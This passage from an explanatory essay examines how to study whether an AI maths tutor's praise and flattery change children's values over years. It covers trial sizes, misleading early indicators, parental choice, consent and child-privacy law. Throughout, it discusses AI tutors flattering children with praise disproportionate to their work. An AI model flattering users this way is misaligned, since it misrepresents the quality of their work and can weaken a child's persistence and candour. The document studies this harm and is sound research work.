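The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.10, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.01, or 1,570 children per group. Because the formula squares the effect, halving the effect quadruples the number of children needed.

| Effect to detect (*d*) | Children per group | Children in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 786 |
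| 0.10 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 12,560 |

The earlier example of a trial with 400 children would have 80% power only for an effect of 0.28 or more.

These figures assume that researchers assign children individually. If they assign whole classes, each extra classmate adds less information, because children in the same class resemble one another. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of total variation that lies between classes. With classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the trial needs 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2 times as many children, or about 6,900.

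Some children will move away or stop taking part. If 30% do, the developer has to recruit 6,900 / 0.7, or about 9,900 children in nearly 400 classes. This is the safe figure because it allows for whole classes dropping out. If the losses are spread across classes, each class shrinks to 17 or 18 children, the multiplier falls to about 1.8, and roughly 8,200 recruits are enough.

Assigning children individually would require only about 4,500 recruits at the same dropout rate, but children with the plainer tutor may pick up attitudes from classmates with the other one. If this shrank the measured effect by a third, the trial would need 2.25 times as many children, which would cancel out the reduction in recruits. Individual assignment makes more sense for a tutor that children use at home.

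Testing every child beforehand also reduces the number of children a study needs. If researchers assign children individually and first and final scores correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the first score cuts that number by a quarter.

Paying testers to find and test the children who quit may be better value than recruiting more children, because a larger sample doesn't remove the bias from dropout. Suppose the 30% who drop out of one group would have scored 0.2 standard deviations below those who stay. The average of those who stay is then higher than the full group's by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations, more than half of the effect the trial is designed to detect.

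### Why look for such a small effect?

An earlier example showed that an effect of 0.10 can matter across a million children even though no parent would notice it. More children are affected when the behaviour is common. If half of all children tend to hide work they are unsure of, the same effect raises that share to 54%, or 40,000 more children in every million.

An effect of 0.10 could still justify changing the tutor's manner, since that is easy to do. But the developer has good reason not to announce that the tutor has changed children's values until the result shows up in a second setting and lasts. Children's values drift by more than this anyway, as they did in the Swiss study, and the effect might fade within months or reflect a slightly different understanding of one question.

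The developer also needs a rule for unclear results. With 1,570 children per group, or the equivalent number in classes, the trial estimates an effect to within about 0.07 either way. Here is how the rule might work when one style seems to make children hide more mistakes than the other:

| Estimated harm | Plausible range | Decision, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 | Move every child to the other style |
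| 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Keep testing, and use the other style for new users |
| 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.09 | Keep both styles, since harm of 0.10 is unlikely |

Neither of the last two results is statistically significant, but only the last is reassuring. A developer that treated every non-significant result as proof of safety could claim safety just by running a small trial.

### Early indicators and how they can mislead

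Two years is a long time for a company that updates its tutor every few months, so it will want an early indicator, a short-term measure that can stand in for an outcome that takes years to appear. One candidate is how often children retry a problem after getting it wrong, which the logs already record.

An early indicator is trustworthy if it meets four conditions:

- It changes well before the later outcome does.
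- Children who score higher on it now tend to do better on the outcome later.
- The product affects the later outcome through the indicator and not by some other route.
- In earlier trials, versions that improved the indicator also improved the outcome.

Developers usually check only whether the indicator predicts the outcome among children, because that needs no experiment. This invented trial of two tutors shows why that check is not enough. The times are how long children work alone on a hard problem, on paper, a year later.

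| | Children who retried rarely | Children who retried often | All 100 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tutor | 70 children, 10 minutes | 30 children, 14 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| Flattering tutor | 40 children, 7 minutes | 60 children, 11 minutes | 9.4 minutes |

A company that chose between the two tutors by how often children retried would have released the wrong one. The flattering tutor got twice as many children to retry often, but a year later its users persisted for less time than the other tutor's users, perhaps because they had come to rely on compliments that they didn't get when working on paper. Retrying looked like an excellent indicator of persistence because, with either tutor, children who often retried went on to work four minutes longer.

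In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients who took the drugs died more than twice as often.

Satisfaction and frequency of use, the indicators that companies watch most closely, are among the least suitable. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, argues that an AI can increase both without supporting a teenager's learning or wellbeing. The experts she consulted saw wellbeing as a set of capacities, such as tolerating frustration and thinking independently. A tutor that removes all frustration could get excellent ratings from children who are losing the ability to cope with it.

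A developer could get a better indicator by measuring children's behavior outside the product. For example, after eight weeks, a researcher could ask children to choose which finished work to show an adult. The developer would still need results from many trials to know whether changes at eight weeks predict changes at two years. Until it has those results, it has good reason to hold back a version that does badly early on, but it can't conclude that a version that does well is safe for years of use.

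### Who decides which influence is acceptable

All these triggers require someone to have decided which changes in children are bad. Most adults would agree that a tutor shouldn't make children more likely to hide their mistakes, but they would disagree about one that made children more competitive or less obedient.

Even a tutor's routine replies favour some values over others, so a developer can't make it fully neutral. Suppose a girl gets a right answer by her own untidy method. "Correct, next question" favours results, "Please use your teacher's method" favours obedience, and "How did you think of that?" favours thinking for oneself. A tutor that only marked answers right or wrong would come closer to neutrality, because it would give no praise. But she would still spend years with a teacher that responded only to whether her answers were right. Letting parents choose from a menu of values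 doesn't make the developer neutral either, because the developer writes the options and picks the default.

The case for parental choice is that parents are responsible for the child, know her best and have to live with the results. Free societies let families differ widely over religion, ambition and discipline, and it would be strange to give a software company more say than parents. Mullin (2026) makes a related objection to a federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Ambrose (2026) prefers parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards to blanket bans and age checks in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*.

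But parents can only choose if they know what the AI does, and in the Australian survey fewer than half of the parents whose child had used a companion knew about it. Some parents would also choose badly. For example, a father might set the tutor to call his daughter a genius, or to express disappointment whenever she scored below 90%.

Shared minimum standards would prohibit conduct that is hard to defend in any family, such as advising a child to keep secrets from her parents or giving praise that misrepresents her work. The main objection is that whoever writes the standards may later add more disputed values. For instance, a rule that every tutor must encourage independence would override the wishes of families who care more about respect for elders, and it would apply to millions of children at once.

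A child has interests of her own that may differ from those of her parents or a regulator. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should hold some of a child's freedoms in trust so that she can still choose how to live when she grows up. On this view, the worst influences are those she couldn't later notice or undo. A tutor that made her dependent on approval would be worse than one that gave her a taste for competition, because dependence would make it harder for her to question anything else she had learned. Critics reply that every upbringing closes off some futures, since nobody can be raised in every religion or trained for both concert piano and Olympic gymnastics. They are right that adults can't keep every option open, but adults can still protect a child's ability to reflect on her own values.

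A developer could combine these positions by refusing to let anyone turn off honest feedback, letting parents choose how competitive or playful the tutor is, and giving the child more say as she gets older. The child should also be able to find out what settings her parents chose. The hard cases are families whose values conflict with the child's ability to reflect, and no measurement will settle what a developer should do in those cases.

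### What parents and experts say they want

Interviews suggest that many parents see an AI's values as their business. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. One mother objected to a scene resembling infidelity because it was "de-emphasizing the committed relationship aspect" that she had tried to teach.

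When judging risk, parents tended to react to a single event, such as a mention of suicide or a flirtatious remark, whereas experts looked at how often something happened and for how long. Many parents wanted alerts about a wide range of sensitive topics, while experts would have told parents only about crises, partly because teenagers who feel watched stop confiding. Slow influence on values contains no single event to report, so an alert system built to the parents' wishes would not have flagged any of the maths tutor's 9,600 compliments. A summary of patterns over a month would reveal the compliments without requiring parents to read their child's conversations.

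Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 about 12 simulated exchanges. They point out that existing parental controls mostly determine whether, when and where a child can use AI, but the parents wanted to influence what the AI said. Nineteen wanted it to correct the child's understanding, for example by explaining what was wrong with a request. Seventeen wanted it to ask what the child meant or offer emotional support, and ten wanted it to refer the child to parents or family guidance.

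In the exchange most relevant to the maths tutor, a child asks how to get only perfect scores and never make a mistake. The chatbot encourages a growth mindset and says that mistakes are normal, which many teachers would applaud. Some parents still objected that it hadn't found out why the child wanted to be perfect. One suggested asking what specifically the child was struggling with. A coder who counted only process praise and person praise would miss that objection.

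The parents disagreed about how the AI should respond, but the study can't show how common such disagreement is, because Driscoll and colleagues deliberately kept exchanges that had worried some parents but not others in an earlier test. Each exchange was also a single question and answer, so the parents couldn't react to a pattern. Neither study interviewed children.

Studies of younger children reach similar conclusions. Parents in *PACEE* (2025), a study of AI support for teaching children about emotions, saw themselves as the main decision-makers and were wary of AI that overstepped family boundaries. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) concludes that an AI's conversations with a child are not enough to judge whether it is appropriate, because it also has to fit the family's relationships and routines.

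A developer that offers choices should make them concrete. People whom Yu and colleagues interviewed found labels such as "Level 1" unhelpful and wanted five to ten examples of each setting. The developer of a tutor could show parents several replies to the same wrong answer and ask which they would prefer their child to hear.

### Consent and children's privacy

Families should be able to use the tutor without joining the research, so the developer needs to ask for the two permissions separately. Before a trial, parents need to know that the style of feedback will vary, that their child's style will be chosen at random, and what researchers will record. Researchers can withhold the exact prediction until the end, as long as they tell parents that they are withholding something, because a parent who knows that the trial is about hiding mistakes may start looking for that behavior.

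A seven-year-old can't weigh up a ten-year study, so researchers should ask her at each session whether she wants to do the puzzles that day, and explain more about the study as she grows up. At 18 she should be able to decide for herself whether to stay in the study, and to have her records deleted.

Assigning one version to a whole class complicates consent. A pupil whose parents refuse would still get that version unless the developer let her use the ordinary one. Either way, her answers and logs should stay out of the study. Families who agree may also be more relaxed about AI than others. Random assignment keeps the comparison between styles fair among these families, but the result may not hold for everyone else.

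The law limits how developers can study children. In the United States, companies generally need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. In EU countries, the age at which a child can consent alone ranges from 13 to 16. From July 2027, California's Adam's Law will also restrict what companies can do with information that children give a companion chatbot. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, allows uses such as providing the service, protecting users' safety and obeying the law, but it does not list research. A developer could argue that studying the effects of praise protects safety, but no court has yet considered that argument, so the law might discourage studies that would reveal harm that develops slowly.

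An independent organisation, such as a university archive, could hold the conversations and let approved researchers analyse them without taking copies. The company should promise not to use research records for training its models or for marketing.

### Conflicts of interest and outside researchers

A developer that studies its own tutor has a reason to prefer some results over others. If children prefer a flattering AI, as the adults studied by Cheng and colleagues did, a finding against flattery could lose the company users. The company can bias the study and still report the results accurately, by choosing a short trial, a vague outcome or an early indicator that flattery improves.

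Publishing the plan in advance removes some of that freedom. The company should also pay an outside team to test the children and analyse the results, under a contract that lets the team publish without the company's permission. Inside the company, someone whose pay doesn't depend on how much children use the tutor should decide whether a trigger has been reached.

To repeat a profile, outside researchers need access to each version of a product, including old ones that the company no longer offers. They also need the children's test results and exposure logs, with the families' permission, to link praise to changes in the children. Smaller companies that can't recruit 9,900 children could pool their users in one trial run by a university, with the same measures for every product.

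A June 2026 draft of Adam's Law would have let qualified researchers study anonymised, aggregated data from safety audits, according to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law contains no such provision. Even the draft would not have given researchers enough to study values, because aggregated data can't show what happened to a child who heard a particular kind of praise.

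### What developers publish and what the law requires

Companies have so far published little that would help a parent judge how an AI product influences a child over years. Driscoll and colleagues note that Google, Apple and Microsoft let parents block AI features, and that OpenAI has announced default rules for how ChatGPT treats teenagers. OpenAI has also described its system for tracking learners, and Anthropic has reported how often Claude flatters its general users, but none of this shows how a product's behavior affects children as they grow up. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, finds that commercial chatbots in general lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting.

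Adam's Law comes closest to regulating the maths tutor's behaviour. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Companies that let children use a companion chatbot will have to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The June draft targeted replies so sycophantic that they were likely to impair a user's autonomy or choices. The final wording is much easier to test, because a developer can use the slope and intercept to compare praise with the quality of the work, without showing how the praise affects a child.

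Whether the law covers the girl's tutor depends on what the tutor can do. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, whatever its maker calls it. A tutor that remembers her and chats about her day might qualify, but one that only sets sums probably wouldn't. The law exempts chatbots that colleges provide solely for education but has no exemption for primary schools.

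The law also requires a risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, which resembles repeating the profile at every update. But an update counts only if it materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs, and a company might argue that a warmer tone doesn't. The assessment covers psychological harm only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". A fall of 0.10 standard deviations in willingness to show mistakes would not be severe for any one child, even if it affected many children. The June draft would have required companies to consider children's developmental stages and data from actual use, but the law includes neither requirement.

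*A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote the bill, lists excessive praise among the outputs for which companies can be liable. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation. A family that sues over emotional harm has to show serious emotional distress, which a gradual change in values would rarely cause. Independent audits must begin by 2029, but they check compliance with the law, not whether children have changed. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably includes most makers of children's tutors.

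Other laws deal less with values. JCOTS counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and New York's governor signed a child-safety law for chatbots in October (Holt, 2026, *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*). Most of the state proposals JCOTS reviewed would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, respond to signs of suicide risk and limit sexual content for minors. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities to distort a person's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, which is closer to the problem here, but a small change in what a child cares about is unlikely to count as significant harm.

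The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the US health secretary to run a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, though it would also block states from passing laws on the same matters. The bill had only been introduced when JCOTS reported in August 2026. Researchers on such a study could add the picture survey and a task on hiding mistakes at little extra cost. They would have to plan for both from the start, because a child can become more competitive or less honest about her work without showing any sign of poor mental health.
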